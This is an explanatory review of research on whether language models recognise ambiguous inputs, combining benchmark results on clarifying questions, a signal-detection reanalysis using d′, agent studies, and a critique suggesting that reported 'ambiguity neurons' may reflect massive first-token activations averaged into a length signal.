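| Llama 2 70B Chat | 85% | 57% |

GPT-4 scored only 64% on the true/false questions, although in another experiment 98% of its choices matched the reading most people prefer. These models are now several generations old, and some may have failed because of the wording of the questions rather than the ambiguity. But Mo and colleagues found a similar gap in newer models with a much simpler yes-or-no question, whether a Chinese sentence was ambiguous. The models answered correctly between 43% and 63% of the time.

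## Do models say that an input is ambiguous, asked or unasked?

A model can give weight to two readings of a sentence without being able to say that there are two. *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced AmbiEnt, the first broad test of whether models can put the readings into words. Each of its 1,645 examples pairs a statement with a claim, and the task is to decide whether the statement makes the claim true, makes it false or leaves it open. An example counts as ambiguous if different readings lead to different answers. For instance, "John and Anna are married" rules out "John and Anna are not a couple" only if they are married to each other. About a third of the examples are ambiguous, and each of those comes with an unambiguous rewrite for every reading.

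The researchers first checked how people handled the ambiguous examples. Nine crowdworkers judged each one, and when they had to choose a single answer, they agreed only slightly more than chance would produce. When they saw the possible readings written out, they accepted the correct ones 96.7% of the time, but they also accepted 46.7% of the near-paraphrases added as distractors. So people readily recognise a second reading when shown it, which is easier than noticing it unaided.

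### What GPT-4 could do in 2023

The hardest test for the models was writing out a sentence's possible readings. The prompt identified the sentence as ambiguous and included four worked examples. Crowdworkers judged 32% of GPT-4's responses correct, compared with about 90% of the linguists' own rewrites. Even 32% may be too high, because models sometimes just added the conclusion to the sentence. For "He always ignores his mother's advice to follow his own dreams", ChatGPT added "and therefore does follow his dreams" to one version and "does not" to the other. It never explained that following his dreams might be either her advice or his reason for ignoring it.

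Another test used the same kind of true-or-false questions as Kamath and colleagues, about what a sentence may, cannot or can only mean. GPT-4 got 63.0% of them right, compared with 50% for guessing. For 76% of the pairs of readings, it also contradicted itself by agreeing that the sentence might mean either one, that it could only mean the first, and that it could only mean the second.

Some models did much better when they didn't have to say anything about the sentence. Liu and colleagues had each model continue a clear rewrite, *d*, and then measured how much less probable those continuations, *c*, became after the ambiguous sentence, *a*:

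average of [log P(c | d) − log P(c | a)]

A small value means that the model also gave such continuations a high probability after the ambiguous sentence. The value should be smaller for the true readings than for a sentence with one noun swapped. For FLAN-T5, an older Google model, it was smaller in 81% of the examples, compared with 33% by chance. Yet when asked to write out the readings, FLAN-T5 never produced an acceptable set. GPT-4 was not tested this way because OpenAI did not provide the probabilities.

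GPT-4 is several generations old, so these scores are out of date. The prompts for the writing test also revealed that the input was ambiguous, so the test could only show whether a model can find the different readings once it knows they exist. Evidence on whether models detect ambiguity on their own comes mostly from other tests.

### Questions with a detail missing

Su and Cardie took their questions from AmbigQA, a 2020 dataset built from questions people typed into Google. Annotators looked for every plausible answer to each question and, when they found more than one, wrote a more specific question for each answer. They found that over half the questions were ambiguous, often because the question left out a detail such as a year or a version.

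"Unambiguous" means that the annotators found only one answer, though they might have found another if they had searched longer. The "ambiguous" label doesn't distinguish questions with two equally likely answers from questions with an obscure second answer that the person asking almost certainly did not want.

Su and Cardie sampled 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, which labels 575 of them ambiguous and 425 unambiguous. They tested ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Alibaba on two tasks. In one, the model had to answer the question. In the other, it received a definition of ambiguity and had to judge whether the question was ambiguous and list any readings. They ran both tasks with and without Wikipedia passages about the question.

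When the task was to answer, the models nearly always did. Without passages, seven of the ten answered more than 95% of the ambiguous questions, and the other three answered between 86% and 93%. Clarifying questions were very rare. Claude Haiku asked the most, in 4.9% of its responses to ambiguous questions, and seven models asked in less than 1%. With passages, no model asked more than 2.4% of the time. (The paper calls its two Claude models version 3.5, but one of its tables lists version 4.5.)

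When asked to judge whether questions were ambiguous, most models called 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones ambiguous. Su and Cardie conclude that models often detect that a question is ambiguous but don't show it. That conclusion depends on how well the models could tell ambiguous questions from unambiguous ones, since a model that called every question ambiguous would score 100% on the ambiguous ones.

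### Separating sensitivity from bias

Psychologists deal with this problem by counting two things. A hit is an ambiguous question that the judge calls ambiguous, and a false alarm is a clear question that the judge calls ambiguous. They combine the two rates into a measure of sensitivity called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z(p) is the value below which a proportion *p* of a standard normal distribution lies. The measure assumes that each question gives the judge a stronger or weaker impression of ambiguity, and that the judge says "ambiguous" when the impression passes a threshold. If the impressions are normally distributed, with the same spread for ambiguous and unambiguous questions, d′ is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. Lowering the threshold raises both hits and false alarms but leaves d′ unchanged.

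For example, a judge with 70% hits and 60% false alarms has a d′ of 0.27. A far more cautious judge with 15% hits and 10% false alarms has almost the same d′, 0.25. A d′ of zero means the judge cannot tell ambiguous questions from unambiguous ones. Given one question of each kind, a judge with a d′ of 1 would pick out the ambiguous one about 76% of the time.

The table gives d′ for all ten models, calculated from Su and Cardie's results. The other figures are for questions without passages.

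| Model | Hits | False alarms | d′ | d′ with passages | Asked for clarification (ambiguous / clear) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.3% / 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.5% / 0.0% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.5% / 0.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 65.2% | 60.5% | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.2% / 0.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 60.3% | 49.2% | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.5% / 0.0% |
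| GPT-4.1 mini | 61.2% | 41.4% | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.7% / 0.2% |
| Claude Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 0.63 | 0.89 | 2.3% / 0.2% |
| Claude Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 0.19 | 0.63 | 4.9% / 5.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 0.04 | 0.42 | 1.9% / 2.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.0% | 63.3% | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.3% / 0.0% |

GPT-4 and GPT-4o have almost the same sensitivity (d′) to ambiguity, although GPT-4 recognised by far the smallest share of ambiguous questions and GPT-4o the largest. The difference arose because GPT-4 was much more reluctant to say "ambiguous". When rates are close to zero, however, small differences in them change d′ a lot. Su and Cardie describe GPT-4's accuracy on clear questions as "around 90%", which would mean 10% false alarms and a d′ of only 0.25. Their table gives 94.1%, which doubles d′. The sample sizes also make each d′ uncertain by about ±0.2, so GPT-3.5 Turbo and the two Qwen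 models may have been guessing when they had no passages.

The passages also look more useful when judged by d′, which rose for nine of the ten models. Su and Cardie report that the passages did little to help models recognise ambiguous questions, and suggest that models took them as a sign that the question had an answer. Several models did call fewer questions ambiguous when given the passages, but their false alarms fell by more than their hits. The passages may have helped the models judge ambiguity, or may only have brought their judgements closer to those of annotators who had also relied on Wikipedia.

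### Did the models know?

The results support a weaker version of the claim that models recognize ambiguity but don't reveal it. Some models could partly distinguish ambiguous questions from clear ones, but this had almost no effect on how often they asked for clarification. Given one ambiguous and one clear question without passages, even GPT-4.1 would pick the ambiguous one only about 68% of the time. It also called more than half of the clear questions ambiguous, so that answer is poor evidence that it had recognized an ambiguity.

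Errors in AmbigQA's labels could make the models look worse than they were. But about half of the 425 "unambiguous" labels would have to be wrong to explain all of GPT-4.1's false alarms. GPT-4.1 also called 52% of the more specific rewrites ambiguous, which the annotators had written to have only one answer.

Even when models gave the right label, their reasons sometimes differed from the annotators'. Models said more often than humans did that several people or things shared a name, and less often that the question left its scope open, as "Where did fighting happen in WWI?" does. A model could therefore call a question ambiguous because of a name and fail to notice which detail the question lacked.

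The evidence that models "do not show" what they know has gaps too. GPT-5 nano sorted the responses by whether they contained an answer, a refusal or a clarifying question, with no category for an answer that listed several readings or stated which one it assumed. If a model replied that *MasterChef Junior* started on one date in the United States and another in Britain, the reply would count simply as an answer, even though it addresses the ambiguity. Su and Cardie also say that the model "is asked to answer it directly" in this task. If the prompt included that instruction, a model that did not ask for clarification was following it.

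GPT-5 nano's labels also contain mistakes. According to them, GPT-4.1 answered 99.5% of the ambiguous questions, asked for clarification in 0.3% of cases and never refused. At least 99.2% of the responses must then have been only answers, but the reported figure is 91.7%. This gap of more than 7 points is larger than any of the clarification rates, so the small differences between models are not reliable. The conclusion that clarifying questions were rare is probably still safe.

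Claude Haiku and Qwen2.5-14B asked few clarifying questions, with no apparent connection to ambiguity. They asked slightly more often when the original question was clear than when it was ambiguous. Claude Sonnet asked less often than Haiku, but nearly always about ambiguous questions.

### Asking about ambiguous sentences

Ambiguity can come from wording as well as from missing details. *Uncovering the Fragility of Trustworthy LLMs through Chinese Textual Ambiguity* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents 900 Chinese sentences with more than one meaning, each with clear rewrites. One can mean either that the police found a door with no lock or that they found a door nobody had locked. Eight models had to say whether a sentence was ambiguous. Each model's score is the average of its accuracy on ambiguous sentences and its accuracy on clear ones, so guessing gives 50%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 63%,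 and the others scored between 50% and 58%.

Wu and colleagues say that the two models built for reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B, often call clear sentences ambiguous. The published scores are consistent with a test set in which about a third of the sentences were ambiguous. If that was the proportion, Qwen3-235B said "yes" to about 85% of the ambiguous sentences and 77% of the clear ones, for a d′ of about 0.3. DeepSeek-R1 said "yes" to about 57% and 30%, for a d′ of about 0.7. The criticism therefore fits Qwen3-235B much better than DeepSeek-R1.

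A small classifier trained for the task got 94.7% of the sentences right. It may have learned to recognize rewrites rather than ambiguity, because the clear sentences were rewrites of the ambiguous ones and the classifier also received each sentence's length.

The researchers also asked the models what the sentences meant, without mentioning ambiguity. DeepSeek-R1 gave 40% of the readings the annotators had listed, and telling it that the sentence was ambiguous raised this by less than one percentage point. No model gave all the readings for any sentence, which suggests that the marking was very strict.

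One-word answers may also understate what models can do. Mo and colleagues found that without room to reason, many models, especially the Gemma 3 models, strongly favoured one answer, such as "yes", whatever the sentence. Chen and colleagues got results near chance when they asked models directly. Karamolegkou and colleagues compared models' answers with what probes could find in their hidden states.

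More reasoning does not reliably fix the problem. AbstentionBench, a 2025 benchmark that includes underspecified questions, has the subtitle "Reasoning LLMs fail on unanswerable questions". A reasoning model can also mistake clear input for ambiguous input. In *Correct-Detect* (2025), OpenAI's o3 had to identify whom a pronoun referred to or say that it was ambiguous. It detected 73% of the ambiguous cases with one prompt and 84% with another, but correctly answered only 42% and 36% of the clear ones. Even if all its errors on the clear cases were false alarms, its d′ would be 0.40 and 0.66, within the range of the better models in Su and Cardie's study.

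### What agents do with incomplete requests

The newest evidence concerns agents, models that use tools such as a web browser to carry out tasks over many steps. A misunderstanding can do more harm when the model is an agent, because it may spend money or send a message before anyone notices.

*PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao et al., 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 74 web tasks. Another model played the user and reworded each task in the style of, for example, a retired person or a busy manager, often leaving something out. The model being tested could ask this simulated user up to five questions. On tasks that involved finding information, GPT-6 Astra asked at least one question in 23.0% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%. None of the other seven models did so in more than 5%.

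These rates are higher than in Su and Cardie's study, but they don't show that the agents had noticed what was missing. GPT-6 Astra asked almost as often when it received the original, complete instructions (21.1% of runs, though there were only 38). Across all the models and tasks, only 24% of the 609 questions were about a requirement the user had left out. Another 53% were about something the user had already said.

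Both models asked the user a question in about half of the runs when the task involved an action, such as sending an email. Many of these questions were probably requests for approval. Agents asked in 78% of runs where the user wanted to review the action first, and in 16% of runs where the user simply told them to act.

Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, counted stated assumptions as well as clarifying questions. They removed details from research questions and gave the resulting questions to three agents that search the web and write long reports. The table shows how the agents responded to the vaguest versions and gives the range across three sets of questions.

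| Agent | Asked for clarification | Stated an assumption | Showed no awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 13–18% | 8–33% | 55–74% |
| DR Tulu-8B | 0–1% | 13–51% | 48–87% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 1–2% | 6–18% | 80–93% |

The variation in the middle column shows how much a study can miss by counting only clarifying questions. On one set, DR Tulu almost never asked one but stated an assumption half the time.

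Showing no awareness was not always a failure, because some of the shortened questions made sense on their own. One original question asked about using an inhaled drug to control bleeding after a tonsillectomy. Without the tonsillectomy, it became a general question about the drug and bleeding, and DR Tulu wrote mostly about bleeding in the lungs. Its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42 because the marking scheme still covered tonsillectomy, which nothing in the shortened question suggested. Wen and colleagues classified only the responses to shortened questions, so their results don't include a false-alarm rate.

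In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) removed or blurred the goal, context or restrictions in 48 computer tasks. When the request left out a restriction, such as a ban on opening certain files, agents still completed 77.5% of the tasks, but every completed run broke a rule that the researchers still enforced. An agent can notice that a request for a report doesn't give a topic, but it is much less likely to notice that a ban is missing.

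### When is it right to answer without asking?

A model that answers directly may be making a sensible choice. Suppose the likeliest reading has a probability *p*, acting on the wrong reading costs the user *L*, and answering a clarifying question costs them *c*. If the question would settle the matter, it is worth asking when

(1 − p) × L > c

Suppose a wrong answer wastes a minute and a question takes ten seconds. Answering directly then wastes an average of three seconds when *p* is 95%, so it makes sense to answer, but 24 seconds when *p* is 60%, so it makes sense to ask. An agent about to delete files should ask even at 95%. The Minecraft builders may have made a similar calculation.

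Asking for clarification also makes less sense when a model is bad at detecting ambiguity. If GPT-4.1 had asked whenever it judged a question ambiguous, it would have done so for 434 of Su and Cardie's 575 ambiguous questions and 220 of their 425 clear ones. A third of its requests would have been unnecessary, not counting any about ambiguous questions with one obvious reading.

Li and colleagues required GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question before acting. Its average score on the reworded tasks barely changed, from 43.4% to 42.1%, but its success rate on action tasks with complete instructions fell from 58.3% to 47.2%. That drop came from only a few tasks and happened because the simulated user invented requirements, such as a year for which the website had no data. Real users might do this less often, so the experiment is stronger evidence that forced questions are often the wrong ones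 than that asking is harmful.

Listing the readings avoids a delay, but each reading needs a correct answer. AmbigQA's ambiguous questions have about four specific versions each. Without being given passages, GPT-4.1 answered 55.0% of these versions correctly, but it got every version right for only 21.4% of the ambiguous questions. A full list of its answers would therefore usually contain at least one error.

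Stating the assumed reading is less of a burden, since it takes a few words and the user can ignore it if it is right. Wen and colleagues found that for three of the four ways of shortening a question, reports with stated assumptions lost more quality than reports that showed no awareness that anything was missing. They suggest that agents may state assumptions mainly when the shortened question leaves out something important. Their scores measure only how well a report meets the original request, not whether it lets the user see that the agent has guessed wrong.

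### Does training reward direct answers?

Su and Cardie suspect that models rarely ask for clarification because the people who rate responses during training prefer direct answers. Raters may well prefer such answers, because they usually judge one response at a time and never suffer the consequences of a misunderstanding.

But Su and Cardie's results would look much the same if the prompt had told the models to answer, or if the models were too unsure whether the input was ambiguous to make asking worthwhile. A proper test would train copies of one model with different rewards for clarifying questions, then check whether they asked at different rates but still detected ambiguity equally well.

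Models differ in ways that training could explain. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), three models each worked on 100 incomplete office tasks and could use a tool to ask the user questions. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. *LHAW* (2026) found that when GPT-5.2 asked questions, it often asked for more information than it needed, while the Gemini models tended to ask for too little. A model can apparently learn to handle ambiguity without becoming less capable. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) trained a small Qwen model to deal with ambiguous requests, and it did as well as the original on tests of mathematics and general knowledge.

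But training can't be the whole explanation, because the same models ask more or less often depending on the software around them. Huang and colleagues ran five models in four harnesses, the programs that give an agent its tools and manage its work. In three of the harnesses, the models asked for clarification in 8.5% to 10.7% of runs with incomplete instructions. In the fourth, NullClaw, they asked in 26.6% of those runs.

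## Can ambiguity be read from a model's internal states?

How often a model asks about an ambiguity depends on its training, its prompt and the software around it, so its questions are poor evidence of what it has registered. Hidden states are more direct evidence. If they differ between ambiguous and clear inputs, a probe should be able to tell the two apart, and several probes have done this much more accurately than models do when asked. But a probe will use any difference that helps it separate the two groups, even one unrelated to ambiguity. In the most striking study, the hidden-state values that the probe relied on most may mainly reflect the length of each question.

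### How a probe works

Researchers train a probe to distinguish inputs labelled ambiguous from those labelled clear, using hidden states from a chosen layer, and test it on inputs it has not seen. The layer produces a separate hidden state, a list of numbers, for each token, so the researchers either use one token's list or average them all.

The usual probe is a logistic regression. If *z* is the list of numbers for an input, the probe estimates the probability that the input is ambiguous as

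p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·z + b)))

Here w·z means multiplying each number in *z* by its own weight and adding up the results, and *b* is a constant. Training chooses the weights and the constant that minimise the average of

−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

where *y* is 1 for an ambiguous input and 0 for a clear one. This penalty is largest when the probe is confident and wrong. The language model itself does not change.

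Suppose *z* contains only one number, its weight is 0.8 and *b* is −20. An input with a value of 30 gives 0.8 × 30 − 20 = 4, and the probe puts the probability of ambiguity at 98%. An input with a value of 20 gives −4, and the probability is 2%. The probe's cutoff is therefore 25. When *z* contains thousands of numbers, the cutoff applies to their weighted sum.

A probe is too simple to do much reasoning of its own, so if it can tell ambiguous questions from unambiguous ones, the hidden states must already contain information that distinguishes them, in a form that is easy to extract. That information may not be about ambiguity. For example, if only the ambiguous questions were in capital letters, a probe could score 100% by detecting capitals.

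### Near-perfect scores on questions with a missing detail

Zhang and colleagues probed three instruction-following models: Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 7B. They took questions from AmbigQA and SituatedQA, a dataset of questions whose answers depend on a time or place. For each dataset, they trained a probe on 400 ambiguous and 400 clear questions and tested it on 1,000 of each. The probe's input was the average of the hidden states over all tokens, usually at layer 14, near the middle of the network.

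They also tried several methods that need no probe. For some, they prompted the model to label a question as ambiguous or clear, or to choose between answering it and asking for clarification. For another, they had the model rewrite the question more specifically and checked whether this made its predictions less uncertain. The last column of the table gives the best score from these methods for each model and dataset, where guessing would score 50%.

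| Model | Dataset | Probe using every number | Probe using one to three numbers | Best method without a probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | AmbigQA | 93.3% | 90.3% | 59.5% |
| | SituatedQA | 94.1% | 92.4% | 62.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | AmbigQA | 90.7% | 88.6% | 60.3% |
| | SituatedQA | 95.4% | 94.0% | 55.8% |
| Gemma 7B | AmbigQA | 95.3% | 92.0% | 55.8% |
| | SituatedQA | 97.1% | 96.9% | 61.3% |

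The fourth column shows the surprising result. To find out which numbers mattered, Zhang and colleagues ranked the positions in the list, called dimensions, by the size of their weights in the trained probe. They then added random noise to the top few. Disturbing one dimension in Mistral or Gemma, or three in Llama, was enough to sharply reduce the probe's accuracy. New probes that used only those dimensions did nearly as well as the full ones, and the same dimensions ranked highest for both datasets. The researchers call them "ambiguity-encoding neurons".

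The signal also appeared in early layers. Probe accuracy stopped rising before layer 5 in all three models, and the probe that used Gemma's single dimension passed 90% at layer 2.

These scores look almost too good. Accuracies of 90.7% to 97.1% correspond to a d′ of about 2.6 to 3.8 if a probe's errors are evenly divided between the two classes. The highest d′ in Su and Cardie's results was 0.89, for much larger models that had Wikipedia passages to consult. It would be surprising if a single number inside Mistral 7B distinguished ambiguous from unambiguous input so much better than GPT-4.1 did.

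The two studies set different tasks, however. Su and Cardie kept both clear and ambiguous questions in the askers' own words. Zhang and colleagues paired each ambiguous question with a more specific rewrite, which served as the clear question. Their probes therefore had to distinguish original questions from rewrites with a detail added, which may be much easier than recognising ambiguity.

### What a rewrite adds

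One ambiguous question is "Who won MVP at the All-Star game 2018?" Its clear partner, "Who won MVP at the NBA All-Star game in 2018?", is two words longer because it adds the league and an "in". In a pair from SituatedQA, "Who was the president in 1989?" becomes "Who was the president in 1989 in Russia?" Russia had no president in 1989, so this "clear" question has more detail but no correct answer.

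A probe could therefore do well by detecting place names, prepositions or long questions. Some of these cues are available before a model has done much processing. In work on a method called AmbiSteer, a probe identified ambiguous questions 88.8% of the time at layer 0, the start of the network. Wu and colleagues' classifier for Chinese sentences even had each sentence's length as an input.

Averaging over tokens can encode input length in what a probe reads. The particular dimensions Zhang and colleagues found suggest that this happened with their probes, although they did not supply length directly.

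### Huge numbers on the first token

In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that a few values in a model's hidden states are far larger than the rest. In Mixtral, a larger relative of Mistral 7B, the largest was about 7,100, while the typical size was 0.3. These values appear in the same few dimensions whatever the text says, and most often on the first token. For Mistral 7B, they report dimension 2070, the same dimension that Zhang and colleagues identified as the model's ambiguity-encoding neuron.

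The match is just as exact for Llama. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the huge values in Llama 3 8B are in dimensions 788, 1384 and 4062.

| Model probed | Dimensions the probe relied on | Dimensions known to hold huge values |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 2070 | 2070 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 788, 1384, 4062 | 788, 1384, 4062 (measured in Llama 3 8B) |
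| Gemma 7B | 1995 | Gemma has such values, but 1995 is unconfirmed |

Llama's hidden states have 4,096 dimensions, so the chance of picking the probe's top three at random is about one in 11 billion.

The Llama comparison involves two versions of the model, 3 and 3.1, but there is indirect evidence that the huge values are also present in 3.1. Oh, Shin and Oh (2024), in *House of Cards*, traced the values in Llama 3 8B to a few sets of weights in the second layer, chiefly numbers 2427 and 198. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, found the same two numbers at the same layer in a DeepSeek model built on Llama 3.1 8B. Models with these huge values also tend to give the first token disproportionate attention. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) reports this pattern from layer 1 onwards in Llama 3.1 8B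 Instruct, the version that Zhang and colleagues probed.

These values would be an odd place for a model to store its judgement of a question, because they behave like constants. In *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) altered them in Mistral 7B v0.3, the base version of the model that Zhang and colleagues probed. They measured the effect with perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. Setting the values to zero raised perplexity from 4.99 to 26 million, so the model could no longer predict text. Replacing each value with an average taken from other texts left perplexity at 4.99. The model depends on the values being large but apparently makes little use of how they vary. Gemma 7B behaved in the same way. Mao and colleagues found huge values on the first token even when they gave a small Llama model five meaningless,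 randomly chosen tokens.

The first token also comes too early to carry information about the question. Software for these models normally puts a start-of-text marker before the prompt. Later tokens can't affect this marker, so its hidden state is the same whether the question is ambiguous or clear. Oh and colleagues found that a marker in this position had the huge values in every family of models they examined, including Llama 3 and Mistral.

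### How averaging turns a constant into a length signal

A constant can't distinguish one question from another, but an average that includes it can. Let *M* be the huge value on the first token and *T* the number of tokens. If the other tokens have small values in that dimension, the average is

(M + the other values) / T ≈ M / T

If *M* is 300, a 10-token question has an average of about 30, and a 15-token question has an average of about 20. The probe described earlier would give the first a 98% probability of being ambiguous and the second 2%. Its dividing line of 25 corresponds to 300 / 25 = 12 tokens, so it would label shorter questions ambiguous and longer ones clear, regardless of what they ask.

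A prompt may also contain standard text around the question. If this text adds 20 tokens to every prompt, the averages become 10 and about 8.6. They are closer together but still in the same order, and training can make up for the smaller gap with a larger weight.

This explanation is an inference from separate papers, not something Zhang and colleagues report, but it accounts for several of their other results. Oh and colleagues found that the huge values first appear in layer 2 in both Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, which would explain why Zhang and colleagues' probes reached almost full accuracy within the first few layers. The values then stay nearly constant through the middle of the network, where the main probes took their readings.

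It also explains a comparison that Zhang and colleagues offer as further evidence. They calculated how much the average value of each important dimension differed between ambiguous and clear questions, and their chosen dimensions differed most. But a dimension with values in the hundreds can easily show a bigger difference than one with values below 1. Adding noise doesn't establish what a dimension measures either. It shows that the probe relies on the dimension, which would be equally true if the dimension measured length.

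Length alone may not explain the result. To sort 90% of the questions correctly by length, the two groups' averages would have to be about 2.6 standard deviations apart, assuming that lengths in each group are normally distributed with the same standard deviation. If that standard deviation were two tokens, the rewrites would have to be about five tokens longer on average. The two published examples are only two words longer. Those rewrites may be unusually short, or the probe may also be detecting something other than length.

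The other tokens may not always have small values, either. In Mistral and Mixtral, huge values can also appear on punctuation and on words such as "of" and "and". If rewrites contain more of these words, the average would depend on wording as well as length, but the probe would still be detecting common words rather than ambiguity.

For Gemma, the explanation is only a guess. Gemma's internal states contain huge values, its probe also depended on one dimension (1995), and the signal also appeared early, but it has not been established that the huge values are in that dimension.

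The remaining dimensions might still contain a real ambiguity signal, even though using all of them added only 0.2 to 3.3 percentage points in the table of results. Length and a real signal could both identify most of the rewrites, in which case a probe that already had one would gain little from the other. Training a new probe without the dimensions that have huge values would show how much signal the rest contain, provided that length was no longer a clue.

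### Do the other tests rule out length?

Zhang and colleagues trained the small probes on one dataset and tested them on the other, and the probes still worked well. They take this as evidence that the dimensions represent ambiguity in general. The result does rule out a probe that has only memorised the topics or phrasing of one dataset, but the probes may still be detecting length. In both datasets the clear questions are rewrites with extra detail, so a length cutoff learned on one dataset could also work on the other.

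On 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions that mostly have one answer, the probes correctly classified between 88.7% and 98.5% as clear. This test is better in one respect, because the questions weren't made by adding detail to ambiguous ones. But quiz questions tend to be long and full of clues, so a probe that classified every long question as clear would also get most of them right.

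The TriviaQA test also contains almost no ambiguous questions, so it measures only false alarms, and a probe that called every question clear would score nearly 100%. The probes didn't do that on AmbigQA, but we don't know whether they can recognise a long ambiguous question, or a short clear one such as "Who wrote Hamlet?", which would be a more demanding test than a quiz question three times its length.

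Steering these dimensions changed how the models answered, but this could happen even if the dimensions normally reflect length, because altering a dimension's value can change a model's behaviour whatever that dimension usually reflects.

### The telescope sentence and its 142 variants

Length is much less likely to explain the probe results of Karamolegkou and colleagues, who used ambiguous sentences rather than incomplete questions. They swapped individual words in 40 sentences to produce 1,529. Some swaps preserved the ambiguity, such as replacing "telescope" with "binoculars", and others removed it, such as replacing "telescope" with "book".

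The four models did poorly when asked whether sentences were ambiguous. On sentences with structural ambiguities, their average accuracy ranged from 36% to 53%, while random guessing would score 50%. On sentences with ambiguous words, it ranged from 27% to 49%. Gemma scored 27% by answering yes to almost every sentence, which means only about 27% of those sentences were ambiguous. A model that always answered no would have scored about 73%.

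The researchers then trained probes on 142 variants of the telescope sentence, using the hidden state of one token at a time instead of an average. They divided the sentences into fifths and tested each fifth with a probe trained on the other four.

| Token | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|
| First noun or first verb | 0.6–0.7 |
| Last noun | 0.9 or higher from layer 5 |
| Final punctuation | 0.9 or higher from layer 5 |
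| End of the prompt | 0.85–0.90 from layer 12 |

Each probe read a single token's hidden state, so averaging could not have turned a huge value on the first token into a length signal. The variants are also nearly the same length. But the last noun usually determines the label. The man can see the woman through a telescope, binoculars or a camera, but not through a book, a dress or a gyroscope. A probe that only separated things people look through from other nouns would score highly without detecting that any sentence had two readings.

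Understanding why the sentence is ambiguous partly involves knowing what a telescope is for, but that isn't enough, because "The man bought the telescope" mentions the same instrument and isn't ambiguous. All 142 sentences came from one original, so a probe never had to tell an ambiguous sentence from an unambiguous one that mentions the same instrument.

The first row of the table gives a baseline. Hidden states at "man" or "saw" can't reveal which noun is coming, so they can't reveal whether it will leave the sentence ambiguous. The probes still reached an accuracy of 0.6 to 0.7 there, perhaps because one class was larger than the other or because the swaps changed earlier words in ways that correlated with the labels. Either way, the later scores of 0.9 are an improvement on 0.6 or 0.7 rather than on the 0.5 expected from guessing between two equal classes.

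The bottom row is more interesting because it covers the end of the prompt, where the model begins its answer. By layer 12, the information that separated the two groups had reached that point. So if the model judged these sentences wrongly, it did so despite having that information. But the information may have been a fact about the noun, which the model would still have had to combine with the rest of the sentence.

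Karamolegkou and colleagues conclude that hidden states contain ambiguity-related information that the models fail to use in their answers. But the comparison favours the probes, because each probe learned from more than 110 labelled variants of the same sentence, while the models judged a range of sentences without examples. People would also sort the variants better after studying a hundred labelled ones.

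They also looked for an overall pattern by reducing the hidden states to the few directions in which they varied most. Ambiguous and clear sentences formed clusters, but no direction clearly measured ambiguity. Some clusters around the original telescope sentence contained both kinds. The researchers think this may reflect memorisation, since many of the original sentences are online.

Both studies included Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, but in one a single dimension separates ambiguous from clear questions, while in the other the difference has no obvious direction. The models could represent missing details and structural ambiguities differently. The results would also differ in this way if the single dimension measured length, because length could not distinguish between sentences that were all about equally long.

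### Which layers are most useful?

Ambiguity may be easier to detect from the middle of a network than from the end. Park and Kim (2025), in *Where do LLMs Encode the Knowledge to Assess the Ambiguity?*, trained classifiers to detect prompts that could have several correct answers. The classifiers worked better with hidden states from an intermediate layer than from the final layer. Park and Kim also propose a way to train such a classifier without ambiguity labels, which few datasets have.

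A plausible reason is that the final layer has to prepare the model's next token. The answer to "When did the team win the championship?" may start with the same word whether or not the model has registered that the question doesn't name the team, so keeping that information in the last hidden state would do little to help predict the word.

Huge values could produce the same pattern in a study that averaged over tokens. They are present throughout the middle layers, but the last few layers cancel them out, so a length signal would be strong in the middle and weak at the end, as a real ambiguity signal might be. Comparing layers is therefore a good way to choose where to place a probe, but it is poor evidence of what the probe detects.

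### Tests that would tell ambiguity from its surface cues

The easiest test is to train a classifier on only the number of tokens. Zhang and colleagues compared their probes with prompting methods and with a measure of the model's uncertainty, but those comparisons don't show how well length alone would do. If dimension 2070 in Mistral mainly reflects length, a length-only classifier should get about 90% of the AmbigQA questions and 92% of the SituatedQA questions right. If it scored 60%, the explanation would be wrong. A second classifier, trained only on which words appear, would test the role of cues such as place names.

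Another simple test is to leave out the first token before averaging. If the accuracy of the three-dimension Llama probe then collapsed, the huge values would have been responsible for its original accuracy. *Llama Scope* (2024), which trained sparse autoencoders on Llama 3.1 8B, similarly put a start-of-text marker before every document but excluded the marker's hidden states from training.

Researchers could also add words to the ambiguous questions without making them clearer. "Could you please tell me who was the president in 1990?" still doesn't name a country, so a probe that detects ambiguity should give it the same label as the shorter question. If the probe were detecting length instead, it would tend to switch to "clear".

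AmbigQA contains material for a fairer comparison. The clear questions that Su and Cardie used should resemble the ambiguous ones in length and style much more closely than the rewrites do. A probe that had only learned to recognise rewrites would classify most of these clear questions as ambiguous. Errors in the labels would keep even a perfect probe below 100%, but a high score on this comparison would be much more convincing than 93% on rewrites.

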